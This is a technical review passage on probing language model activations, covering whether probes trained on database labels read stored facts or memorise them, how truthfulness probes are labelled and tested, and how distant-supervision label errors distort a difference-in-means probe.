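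The false examples have to come from somewhere else, either from statements made by altering triples or from a model's own wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers. They took questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata triples, and mostly kept those for which the model's most likely answer was correct. That answer was the positive example. They then sampled more answers to the same question until one was wrong.

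## Do probes trained on database labels read facts or memorise them?

A probe's accuracy shows that its input predicts the label, but not why. A probe for birthplaces might read a stored fact from the activation, or it might have learned to associate Italian surnames with Rome. Published probes predict database facts much better than chance, even for entities absent from their training data. Controls usually account for part of that accuracy.

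### Facts read from the subject's name

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their linear maps from subject to answer on 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, across 42 relations and five language models. They got most of their facts from Anthropic's language model Claude, which they prompted to skip any entity it was unsure about.

Ravfogel and colleagues limited the size of each map by giving it a bottleneck of 512 numbers, known as a "rank" of 512. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, each relation's map still has 4.2 million weights. The training set for the people category was 80% of its 866 entries, or about 690 people. A map of this size can fit that many people whatever their labels are, so its training accuracy can't show whether it reads facts or memorises them. They scored it on the other 20%, none of whom appeared in training.

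The main score, Hits@1, is the share of cases in which the first token of the correct answer ranked first. In the best layer, it was between 0.58 and 0.66 for people, depending on the model, and between 0.33 and 0.46 for films. Picking a token at random would succeed about once in 100,000 tries.

A language model had supplied the facts, so they repeated the test with facts from T-REx. This time they used three models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B), maps of rank 256, and activations averaged over the tokens of the subject's name. The maps' Hits@1 in the best layer was 0.53 to 0.55, roughly three to four times the 0.14 to 0.18 scored by always giving the most common answer.

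The average combines relations with very different scores. In the two Llama models, Hits@1 was about 0.85 for the languages a person speaks but only 0.30 to 0.35 for place of birth. There are few common languages, and a name is often a good clue to the right one, whereas a birthplace could be any of thousands of towns. Scoring only the first token also makes some answers easier to get right, since "New York" and "New Orleans" may both begin with the token "New". The filter for known facts is loose too, since a model could have the right answer in its top three predictions for many British names just by predicting "English". Ravfogel and colleagues do not say whether they kept training and test subjects separate in the T-REx experiment.

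They describe T-REx as "human-curated", but software linked the names and matched the triples to sentences, and workers checked only a small sample. *RelBERT* (2023), which used T-REx to train a model of relations between words, describes it as an alignment of Wikipedia and Wikidata, and its test set consisted of about 100 triples verified and selected by hand. The mistake matters little here, because a test of stored facts needs only the right birthplace, and a triple still gives that when it is attached to the wrong sentence. The same mistake would be serious for a probe of expressed relations.

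### Relations between two words or entities

Runge and Hovy found in 2020 that high scores could come from entity types. They represented each entity by averaging BERT's activations over the first 512 words of its Wikipedia page, and they took the relations from DBpedia. Their probe scored 77.8 (an F-score out of 100) at choosing among 244 relations, where guessing would score close to zero. It scored 67.8 at deciding whether two entities were related at all, where guessing would score about 50.

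Entity types explain the difference. The relation between a person and a branch of the armed forces is almost certainly military service, but the types don't show whether this person served in that branch. Runge and Hovy made their unrelated pairs by replacing one entity with another of the same type where possible, so a probe that used only types would fail to identify them.

The same effect appeared when the probe predicted which of two places covers a larger area. BERT's score fell from 75.4 to 67.6 when both places were of the same type, which ruled out easy comparisons between a country and a village. Popularity may have inflated even the lower score, because in 60–70% of the pairs in the tests of area and population, the larger place also had more links from other Wikipedia pages.

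In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied relations between ordinary words. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and trained a logistic regression on the average activation of all tokens. No word appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives accuracy in the best layer for each relation. Guessing would score 0.20.

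| Relation | Example | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | happy, sad | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponym (more specific) | dog, beagle | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernym (more general) | dog, animal | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonym | happy, joyful | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | dog, table | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The sentences never state the relation, so the probe has to get it from what the model has learned about the words, or from their spelling in cases like "happy" and "unhappy". A probe could separate many hypernyms from hyponyms just by detecting which word is more general. That would not be enough to recognise unrelated pairs, which the Llama probe did 93% of the time.

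### Natural sentences matched to a database

None of these probes was trained with distant supervision in the strict sense. There seems to be little or no published work that trains probes on frozen activations from sentences matched to a database. One search of preprints found no such study, but this is weak evidence because a study might use other terms.

Two papers come close to testing this. *Fine-tuning Pre-Trained Transformer Language Models to Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction* used sentences labelled by distant supervision, from the NYT10 collection, but fine-tuned the model instead of training a probe on its activations. *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (2020) trained probes on sentence vectors, but to predict features such as the number of tokens between the two names. The vectors came from systems that had learned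 to extract relations mainly from hand-labelled text.

The nearest result on expressed relations comes from Popovič and Färber. But every sentence they used expressed one of the relations their probe could choose, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show how it would perform on sentences that mention two related entities without stating their relation.

A probe trained on distant supervision would have to handle sentences that mention an entity pair without stating the fact, and database labels can't show whether it does. Because the label depends only on the entity pair, a probe could get a perfect score on a database-labelled test set by recognising each pair and ignoring the rest of the sentence. This might even be easy, since in "Hubble returned to Marshfield" the activation at "Marshfield" may contain the stored fact that Hubble was born there. Using different entities for training and testing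 wouldn't solve the problem, because the model has stored facts about both groups. A clean test set would solve it if it included sentences about the same pair with different labels, such as "Hubble was born in Marshfield" and "Hubble returned to Marshfield".

### How much the training labels give away

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that in Wikidata, one person's birthplace reveals something about another's. They worked with 41 relations from T-REx, with up to 1,000 triples for each, and fitted two simple classifiers to a separate set of triples. Neither classifier used a language model.

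The simpler one always gave the commonest object for the relation and was right 17.3% of the time. Some relations are extremely lopsided: 72% of the answers for "continent" are Antarctica, and 60% of those for "native language" are French. The other classifier, a Naive Bayes model, also used the words w₁ to wₙ in the subject's name:

P(o | r, w₁, …, wₙ) ∝ P(o | r) · P(w₁ | o, r) · … · P(wₙ | o, r)

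Here o is a possible object and r is the relation. The first factor is how common o is, and the others are how often each word occurs in the names of subjects whose object is o. This classifier was right 24.6% of the time. For "manufacturer", accuracy rose from 8.9% to 62.0%, because the classifier learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

BERT scored 31.1% on average when Zhong and colleagues asked it to fill in the blank in handwritten sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". The Naive Bayes model, which had no stored facts, came within seven percentage points of BERT, which had some. For capital cities, where each answer belongs to one subject, the Naive Bayes model scored 0.3% and BERT scored 68.0%. Relations like this give much better evidence of stored facts than nationality or language does.

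Zhong and colleagues then replaced the handwritten words with vectors that they trained to draw correct answers from the frozen model, a method they call OptiPrompt. BERT's accuracy rose to 48.6%. To find out where the gain came from, they labelled a fact "easy" if a classifier fitted only to the training triples could predict it. About 31% of the facts were easy.

| Facts | Handwritten prompts | OptiPrompt | Gain |
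|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 75.6% | 34.1 points |
| Hard | 24.3% | 33.0% | 8.7 points |

Much of the improvement therefore came from facts that could be predicted from the training data. There was still a real gain on the hard facts, although Zhong and colleagues point out that some of these might also be predictable in ways their classifiers missed. Conversely, BERT may have stored some of the easy facts.

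The problem is likely to be worse for activation probes than for OptiPrompt. OptiPrompt's five trained vectors contain 3,840 numbers, while one of Ravfogel and colleagues' maps has millions of weights that can learn the same patterns. Even so, these patterns alone probably don't explain their T-REx result. The most common answer was right about as often in their data as in Zhong and colleagues'. If clues in names added another seven points, the baseline would be about 25%, less than half of what the maps achieved. This is only a rough estimate, because the relations differ and names are especially informative about language and citizenship.

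### Controls for memorising and guessing

#### Separate entities

Keeping training and test entities apart stops a probe from recalling memorised pairs, but the probe can still use common answers, types or clues in names. OptiPrompt learned to guess even though none of its training triples appeared in the test set. Ravfogel and colleagues separated only the subjects. A stricter split would also separate the objects so that, for example, no town in the test set had been an answer in training.

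#### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label, uses the same label wherever the word appears, and trains the probe again. Only memorising can solve this task. The gap between the two scores is called selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A control for a relation probe would give each entity pair a random relation and keep it the same in training and testing. The control is useful when the same pairs appear in both, because a probe will do no better than chance on the random labels of pairs that weren't in its training data, however much it memorises.

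Shuffling labels without keeping them consistent for each entity is a weaker test. In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) studied a version of BART, an earlier transformer, that turns triples into text and sometimes leaves an entity out. Their probe predicted omissions from BART's activations with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. When they shuffled the training labels, the score fell to 0.50, and they concluded that the probe was not just memorising. But shuffling also destroys any link between an entity and its label, so the score would have fallen to 0.50 even if the probe had only memorised which entities BART tends to omit.

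Another of their tests is more convincing because it used entities that appeared in some texts but not others, so remembering the entity was not enough to give the right answer. Balanced accuracy on these entities was 0.74, almost as high as on the full set.

#### Randomly initialised models

A model with random weights has stored no facts, so a probe that succeeds on it must have learned from the labels or the identity of the words. When Faille and colleagues randomised BART's encoder, the part they were probing, balanced accuracy fell to 0.49. Zhong and colleagues found that OptiPrompt still drew some correct answers from a randomised BERT, mostly by making it predict the most common object.

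However, a method that fails on a random model may still be guessing on a trained one. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for useful prompt words, got nothing right on the randomised BERT. On the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. A random network is harder to exploit, so this control can underestimate how much a method guesses.

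In a separate experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on invented facts about 4,096 subjects. They assigned each subject a random attribute for every relation and used each attribute only once per relation, so a probe could not guess from common answers or clues in names. A linear map could still read the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly from the vectors the model had learned for them, provided the vectors were large enough. When they fixed those vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the model, the map did no better than chance. This is the clearest evidence that a linear probe can read stored facts, though only in very small models.

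#### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline uses the same words as the probe but not the model's activations. Ravfogel and colleagues' results at layer 0, before the model's layers process the text, come close to such a baseline. They report mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank. For people, it was 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.69 in the best layer. For programming languages, it rose only from about 0.45 to 0.55. Much of the signal was therefore available from the name's tokens. But layer 0 also contains some stored facts, because the model learns its token vectors during training.

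Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a more worrying comparison in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*. They asked models whether statements written from true DBpedia triples were true or false, then tried to predict which ones each model would get right. For Llama 3.1 8B, always predicting the more common outcome was 67% accurate. A classifier trained on Llama's activations reached 73%, but one that used only vectors from a separate text-embedding model reached 82%.

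An accurate prediction of what a model knows may therefore reflect how widely known the fact is, rather than anything read from the model. The comparison is limited because Sharma and colleagues tried activations from only three layers and split the facts at random without separating entities, and because the embedding models have themselves learned many facts. On facts from YAGO, another knowledge base, the best embedding model reached only 71% accuracy, while always predicting the more common outcome would give 68%.

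#### Masked names

For an expressed relation, a researcher can replace both names with neutral markers and see whether the probe still works. If accuracy falls sharply, the probe was relying on the names. The reverse test keeps the names and removes the other words, and a probe that still does well can't have been relying on them. For stored facts, masking the subject would remove the question, so researchers can instead drop subjects whose names suggest the answer. Zhong and colleagues used a version of their test set filtered this way. BERT's accuracy with handwritten prompts fell from 31.1% to 21.8%, slightly below the 23.8% for always giving the most common answer, and OptiPrompt's fell from 48.6% to 38.4%.

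The main studies used these controls in different combinations:

| Study | Training and test data | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | No shared subjects in the main experiment | Commonest answer, layer 0, invented facts |
| Diera and Scherp | No shared words | Unrelated word pairs |
| Runge and Hovy | Separate sets, 500 examples per label | False pairs of matching type |
| Zhong and colleagues | No shared triples | Commonest answer, name-based classifier, random models, filtered names |
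| Faille and colleagues | Some test entities absent from training | Shuffled labels, random encoder, same entity with different labels |
| Sharma and colleagues | Random split | Commonest outcome, comparison of text embeddings with activations |

Even a probe that passes every control may read information that the model doesn't use. In their one-layer models, Ravfogel and colleagues edited the part of the internal vector that encoded one attribute. The model's answer for that relation changed to match the edit, while its other answers mostly stayed the same. They did not repeat this edit in the large pretrained models, where their evidence is only a correlation. Diera and Scherp altered activations in Llama 3.1 8B, but they measured the effect on their probe's predictions, not on Llama's output.

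## How does a database supply labels for truthfulness?

Distant supervision supplies almost no false statements, so a probe for truthfulness needs another source of examples. The most common method is to write statements from database entries.

### Writing statements from triples

A template such as "[subject] was born in [object]" gives a true statement when the program fills it with a listed triple. For the false statement, the program replaces the object with another of the same type, usually one that the database lists for a different subject of the same relation. Let O_r be the set of all objects listed for relation r, and K again the set of triples in the database. The replacement o′ for subject s should satisfy

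o′ ∈ O_r and (s, r, o′) ∉ K

A program can create false statements by replacing the object in a true one, but if the relation allows several objects, the new statement may also be true. For example, a program that starts with "Elon Musk co-founded Tesla Motors" and rules out only Tesla Motors could pick SpaceX, which Musk also founded, and label the result false. Checking every triple in the database prevents this error only if the database has an entry for SpaceX. Relations with one correct answer, such as birthplace, can also produce wrong labels, because places lie inside other places. "Edwin Hubble was born in Missouri" is true, but the program could label it false if the database lists only Marshfield, a city in Missouri.

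*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from an early dataset, which labels as true the statement that the crocodile "has a habitat of freshwater" and as false the statement that it "has a habitat of various". Crocodiles live in both fresh and salt water, so the second statement is arguably true. It is also ungrammatical, and a probe might learn to recognise it by its grammar alone.

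A probe can also exploit how often each object appears. Suppose a list of cities covers 100 countries and a tenth of the cities are in China. If the program picks each false country with equal probability, only about 1% of the false statements name China, so a statement that names China is true more than nine times out of ten. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark avoided this by choosing each false country as often as it occurred in the true statements, so that the word "China" gives almost no clue to the label.

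Rare pairs are harder to deal with. Text about Hubble hardly ever mentions Ulm, so a model that has read "Edwin Hubble was born in" gives "Ulm" a very low probability. If the activations reflect that surprise, a probe can separate the two classes by detecting unexpected words. It would then fail on obscure truths and popular myths. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. For a statement with tokens t₁ to tₙ, it is

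PP = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

A low value means that the model found the statement predictable.

Negated statements can test for this shortcut. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) adds negations to several existing datasets. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, and "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true. Both contain the same odd pair of words, so a probe that only detects odd pairs will wrongly label the negated statement false.

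### The first probes trained on such statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, took most of their statements from tables, such as a periodic table for chemical elements and a Forbes list for companies. Each cell in a table amounts to a triple, with the row as the subject, the column as the relation and the cell as the object. The tables yielded about 5,500 statements on five topics. ChatGPT wrote another 612 statements about general science, and two people checked them.

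Their probe was a small neural network that read the last token's activation. They trained it on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorising the training statements. In the best layer, its accuracy averaged 83% on Llama 2 7B and 71% on OPT-6.7B, an older model. On Llama 2, accuracy in that layer ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 probes per layer and got nearly identical averages.

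The same network reached 54% accuracy when Azaria and Mitchell trained it on activations from BERT. It would probably have done better if the wording of the statements alone revealed the label. Prompting a language model to judge whether each statement was true gave 56% accuracy.

They also tested the probe on 245 sentences that OPT had written and three people had checked. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to almost 0.9 increased it to about 71% in the better layers. The probe's scores still helped distinguish true sentences from false ones, but they were too high on this kind of text. Correcting the cut-off would require labelled examples of the new text.

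Marks and Tegmark studied linear probes and paid more attention to the design of the statements. For compound statements joined by "and", they made each half true independently with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so that the whole statement is true half the time. For "or", each half is true with probability 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that Marks and Tegmark also intervened on activations along the difference-in-means direction and found a strong causal effect. This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model uses the information the probe detects.

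### Labels from a model's continuation of an article

Templates produce stiff sentences that the model didn't write. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, collected labels from text that the model generates. A hallucination, in their usage, is a fluent but false or misleading output. Their method, MIND, works as follows:

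1. Take a Wikipedia article and use a named entity tagger to find the entities in it.
2. Cut the article just before a randomly chosen entity, somewhere after the first sentence.
3. Have the model continue the text, keep its first sentence, and record its activations.
4. Label the sentence accurate if it begins with the entity from the article, and a hallucination if that entity doesn't appear in it at all.

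Suppose an article reads "Hubble was born in Marshfield, Missouri" and the program cuts it before "Marshfield". A continuation that begins with "Marshfield" gets the label "accurate", and one that begins with "Ulm" gets the label "hallucination".

Unlike distant supervision, MIND takes the answer from the original article, so it needs no database. It labels sentences written by the model rather than by people, so it produces both true and false examples, and the same article can produce different labels for different models.

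The match is still crude. If the model continues with "a small town in Missouri", the sentence is true but gets the label "hallucination". If it continues with "Marshfield, Missouri, in 1901", the label is "accurate" although Hubble was born in 1889. Su and colleagues do not report how often such errors occur in the training labels. Their evidence comes from HELM, a test set of more than 3,300 sentences written by six models. Two people checked each sentence, and Su and colleagues kept only those on which both checkers agreed.

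On single sentences, MIND's scores correlated with the human labels at between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the model. For Azaria and Mitchell's probe, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.05. The best competing method, a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares several answers from the same model, had correlations between 0.31 and 0.41, but it was much slower than MIND. Compared with the time Llama 2 7B Chat took to write the response, SelfCheckGPT took ten times as long and MIND took 3% as long.

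Su and colleagues also tested whether the training text had to come from the model under study. For OPT, the correlation was 0.48 with its own text, 0.41 with text from the base Llama 2 7B and 0.22 with text from MPT-7B. The chat version of Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern, with 0.49 for its own text and 0.24 for OPT's. Applying a probe trained on templated statements to a model's own writing creates a similar mismatch.

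HELM provides little evidence about other kinds of text, however, because the prompts for the training and test sentences came from the same collection of Wikipedia articles, though no article appeared in both sets.

### Do truthfulness probes generalise?

A probe that works on statements about cities might have learned something specific to those statements. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on 41 more varied datasets, and it averaged about 70% accuracy on kinds of task that were not in its training data (question answering, summarising and completing stories).

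Accuracy varied widely across datasets. The difference-in-means probe on Llama 2 7B Chat was 83% accurate on a set of science questions but 59% on Natural Questions, a question-answering set. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct averaged 65% accuracy, about six points below the probe's average. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead was only about one point. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

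Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write convincing wrong answers for many of the datasets that had only correct ones. The correct and incorrect answers in those datasets therefore came from different sources, and a probe may have picked up differences in style.

#### Logic and question answering

Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on templated statements about six topics and tested them on other kinds of text. They used eight versions of Llama, from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and repeated the tests on Mistral 7B. As a control, they gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On statements about animals, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with trained weights.

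In the first test, Bao and colleagues trained the probes on affirmative statements and evaluated them on negated versions of the same facts. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, basic and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, basic and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, basic and instruct | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 |

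Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed earlier failures on negation to the probes. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures occur because less capable models do not represent truth consistently. The trend supports this conclusion, but random scores would pass their test on about three of the six topics, so four passes are weak evidence on their own.

The probes were next trained on all the single statements, including negated ones, and tested on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". On Llama 3.1 8B, every probe passed on every topic, though scores were lower for "or" on three topics. The training set already contained the facts in these pairs, so the test shows that the probes can handle new logical forms but doesn't show whether they can handle new facts.

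To test the probes on new facts, Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and showed Llama 3.1 8B each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The probes did better than chance and generally improved when the prompt began with five worked examples. Giving three of the five examples wrong answers hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the probes' outputs depended on the final answer and not the prompt as a whole.

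Probes trained on MMLU itself generally had a lower AUROC than those trained on simple statements. This may be because Llama hasn't learned many of the answers, so the labels often don't correspond to anything in its activations.

The probes also did better than chance when the correct answer depended on a passage in the prompt. The evidence from summarisation is weaker because the true and false summaries came from different collections, so the probes could have distinguished them by style.

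The most practical test used TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question from Llama 3.1 8B, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. The best probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, so more than a third were still wrong. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. It classified about 67% of answers correctly, compared with 55% for accepting everything.

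#### Plausible falsehoods and the model's own sentences

Servedio and colleagues made the test harder in two stages. They first rewrote Azaria and Mitchell's false statements to make them plausible. A probe could classify some of the originals as false because they sound odd, such as the claim that the zebra "uses flying for locomotion". For each fact, they put every possible object into the template and used the model under study to compute the perplexity of each resulting statement. They kept the fact only if the true statement was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, and they drew the false statement from candidates whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one. For instance, the false symbol for tantalum changed from Cs to Tm.

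The new false statements were often more predictable than the true ones. A probe that relied on perplexity would therefore do badly, but the original probes still did better than chance. Their accuracy on the five table-based topics fell from 83% to 74% in the best layer for Llama 2, and from 72% to 65% for OPT. Probes trained on the new statements instead reached 77% for Llama 2 and 64% for OPT.

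Odd-sounding falsehoods therefore explain some of the earlier accuracy, though less than half of the margin over guessing. The loss varied by topic. Llama 2's accuracy barely changed on cities but fell from 79% to 58% on animals. The new set has only 116 animal statements, so the 58% could be off by about nine points.

In the second stage, the models generated the sentences. Servedio and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B each TriviaQA question ten times and used GPT-4o mini to check every answer against the answer key. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly about half the time, reasoning that it must have some information about the fact but still gets it wrong. They then trained new probes on questions from 13 quiz websites and tested them on questions from a fourteenth.

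Average accuracy in the best layer was 59% for Llama 2 and 58% for OPT. Adjusting the cut-off didn't help, and probes trained on the original templated statements also did badly. On answers to TruthfulQA, new probes scored between 48% and 54%, about the same as guessing. Results were similarly poor on questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, though some of its test topics had fewer than 100 sentences.

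#### Why the two studies disagree

Bao and colleagues conclude that truthfulness probes generalise well to question answering, but Servedio and colleagues conclude that they don't. Both used TriviaQA, but their tests differed in several ways.

| | Bao and colleagues | Servedio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, also Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B |
| Probe | Three linear probes and a small neural network | Small neural network |
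| Training text | Templated statements, affirmative and negated | The model's own answers, or templated statements |
| Questions in the TriviaQA test | Any share of answers correct | About half of answers correct |
| Text in the test set | Example questions, then the question and a short answer | The answer as a full sentence |
| Result on TriviaQA | About 67% of answers classified correctly | 58–59% |

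The choice of model accounts for part of the gap. Bao and colleagues also found that probes on Llama 2 7B failed every negation test, and that the model's activations separated true and false statements poorly for five of the six topics. The two studies therefore agree at least that probes on Llama 2 7B, the one model both tested, are unreliable.

The choice of questions may matter as much. If a model always answered half the questions correctly and the other half incorrectly, a probe that detected only which questions were hard would classify every answer correctly, although it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Question difficulty could have helped the probe in Bao and colleagues' test, but it was almost useless in Servedio and colleagues' test because each question had about as many right answers as wrong ones.

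The 67% and 59% figures therefore measure different abilities. The first matters to someone who wants to filter a model's answers, because recognising hard questions helps with that. The second is closer to a test of whether the activations show that a particular answer is false. Neither study ran the stricter test on Llama 3.1, so it is unclear how much of the better result came from the stronger model and how much from easier questions.

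## What happens when a labelled sentence does not state the fact?

In news text, about a third of the labels that distant supervision gives for common relations are wrong because the sentence doesn't state the relation. If the mislabelled sentences are a random selection, the errors weaken a difference-in-means probe but leave its direction unchanged. If those sentences share a topic, the errors also turn the probe towards that topic.

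### How often the label is wrong

In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) matched Freebase to the New York Times and Wikipedia. For each of three relations, they took 100 matched sentences from each source and counted those that did not express the relation.

| Relation | New York Times | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 38% | 20% |
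| Place of birth | 35% | 20% |
| Contains | 20% | 10% |
| Average | 31% | 16.7% |

Each single figure has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, but the gap between the two averages is too large to be chance. (The paper's introduction gives the Wikipedia average as about 13%, which doesn't fit the three figures.)

One of their examples helps explain the gap. Roger McNamee founded the private equity firm Elevation Partners, and one sentence says so. Another, from a 2007 New York Times article, calls him "a managing director at Elevation Partners". Distant supervision labels both sentences "founded", although many managing directors did not found their firms. A newspaper covers what McNamee does at the firm, so it can mention the two together many times without saying that he founded it. It can also mention a person and their country together many times without stating the person's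 nationality, since people mostly take part in events in their own country. A Wikipedia article about a person usually states the nationality, and after that there is little reason to mention the person and the country together again.

Surdeanu and colleagues found even higher rates in a mixture of Wikipedia, newswire, blogs and telephone transcripts. They examined more than 2,000 matches, and the sentence did not express the relation in 39% of those whose first entity was an organisation and 36% of those whose first entity was a person. Their relations were different and focused more on employment and alternative names, so the comparison with the Riedel figures is rough. The basic aligner in T-REx had an error rate of only 12%, but the workers who checked it were judging whole documents.

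Some wrong labels are unavoidable when a pair of entities has several relations, because a sentence often states only one of them. In an example from Surdeanu and colleagues, the database lists Barack Obama as both born in the United States and employed by it. Two of the four sentences in the example identify him as president, one mentions his birth, and one reports that he ran for the Senate. Attaching both labels to every sentence gives eight labels, of which three are correct.

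### Names linked to the wrong entity

A label can also be wrong because the program linked a name to the wrong database entry. Riedel and colleagues linked names by matching them exactly to an entity's main name in Freebase. This method misses short forms such as "Obama", and it can't distinguish two people with the same name.

In *Type-Aware Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction with Linked Arguments*, Koch, Gilmer and colleagues (2014) compared exact matching with an entity linker, a program that chooses among candidate entries. They trained on a million news articles and tested on newswire documents in which annotators had marked every statement of the target relations.

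| Training text | Test text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Exact match | 21.8% | 7.9% |
| Entity linker | Exact match | 21.1% | 9.6% |
| Exact match | Entity linker | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| Entity linker | Entity linker | 30.5% | 10.0% |

Running the linker on the training text improved precision only when it was also run on the test text. The figures are rough because the test set had 470 marked statements and the best of these systems found about 47 of them.

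Linkers also make mistakes. The one Koch and colleagues used could link "paleontologist" to the entry for palaeontology, a field of study rather than a profession. In "Brian Kain, a 33-year-old accountant", coreference resolution treated the two phrases as the same entity, so Kain was linked to the entry for "accountant". Koch and colleagues do not report how often such errors occur.

Unlike unstated relations, wrong links can also spoil the labels for a probe of stored facts, for example if the program links McNamee to someone else of the same name. Comparing the named entity tagger's type with the type of the linked entry could catch some of these errors, such as a person's name linked to a profession, but it wouldn't distinguish two people with the same name.

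### What the errors do to a difference-in-means probe

#### Random errors shorten the direction

Suppose a probe is meant to detect whether a sentence expresses a relation. Let m₁ be the average activation for sentences that express the relation, and m₀ the average for those that don't. Let a be the share of positive labels that are correct, and b the share of negative labels that are wrong.

Assume first that the errors are unrelated to the activation once the true class is known. The false positives are then a random sample of the sentences that don't express the relation, and the false negatives are a random sample of those that do. The averages of the two labelled groups are

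μ₊ = a m₁ + (1 − a) m₀

μ₋ = b m₁ + (1 − b) m₀

and the probe's direction is the difference between them:

w = μ₊ − μ₋ = (a − b)(m₁ − m₀)

With perfect labels, a is 1 and b is 0, and the direction is m₁ − m₀. Random errors multiply this by a − b, which shortens it without rotating it. If a equals b, the labels carry no information and the direction vanishes. If a is less than b, the direction reverses.

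The average for the New York Times gives a = 0.69. With b = 0.085, the factor is 0.605. This is an illustration, not an estimate for a real dataset, because a and b come from different measurements. The next section covers the source of b.

A shorter direction ranks new sentences in the same order, since every score shrinks by the same factor. But it is harder to estimate, because random variation in the two averages doesn't shrink with the gap between them. Estimating it equally well takes about 2.7 times as many examples (1/0.605²).

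Label errors also shift the probe's cut-off. On a line where m₀ is at 0 and m₁ is at 1, the averages of the two labelled groups are at 0.085 and 0.69. Their midpoint is 0.39 instead of the correct 0.5, so the probe labels too many sentences positive. A small set of hand-checked sentences would be enough to correct this.

*Learning from Label Proportions* calls this kind of mixing a "mutual contamination model". Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) derive the same factor for a wider group of classifiers in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*.

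*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) also requires a to be greater than b, but states this as the two error rates adding up to less than 1.

Logistic regression has no such guarantee. The factor applies cleanly only to a symmetric loss, where the penalties for a score and its opposite always add up to the same number. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that other losses, including the logistic one, gain extra terms that can change the solution. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) gives an artificial dataset on which logistic regression does no better than guessing after random label flips, whatever the flip rate, while a classifier based on class averages is unaffected. This example requires a classifier with no bias term, and probes normally have one, so it is a worst case rather than a forecast. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a strong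 enough penalty on large weights brings logistic regression close to the class-average solution.

#### A shared topic rotates the direction

False positives are rarely a random sample. The managing-director sentence is about a company and one of its senior staff, like many sentences that do state who founded a company. Suppose that the average activation of the false positives is m₀ + d, where d is the shift due to their topic. The direction becomes

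w = (a − b)(m₁ − m₀) + (1 − a)d

With a = 0.69, the extra term is 0.31d. If d is perpendicular to m₁ − m₀, the probe's direction turns by about 27 degrees when d is as long as m₁ − m₀, and by about 46 degrees when d is twice as long.

The correct positives usually share the topic too. Split m₁ − m₀ into a topic part t and a part e that depends on whether the sentence states the relation. If the false positives have the same topic but don't state the relation, then d = t, and the formula simplifies to

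w = (1 − b)t + (a − b)e

Perfect labels would give t + e. With the example figures, the noisy labels keep 91.5% of t, the topic part, but only 60.5% of e, the part the probe is meant to read. Adding more sentences of the same kind wouldn't help, because the formula already gives the averages over an unlimited number of them.

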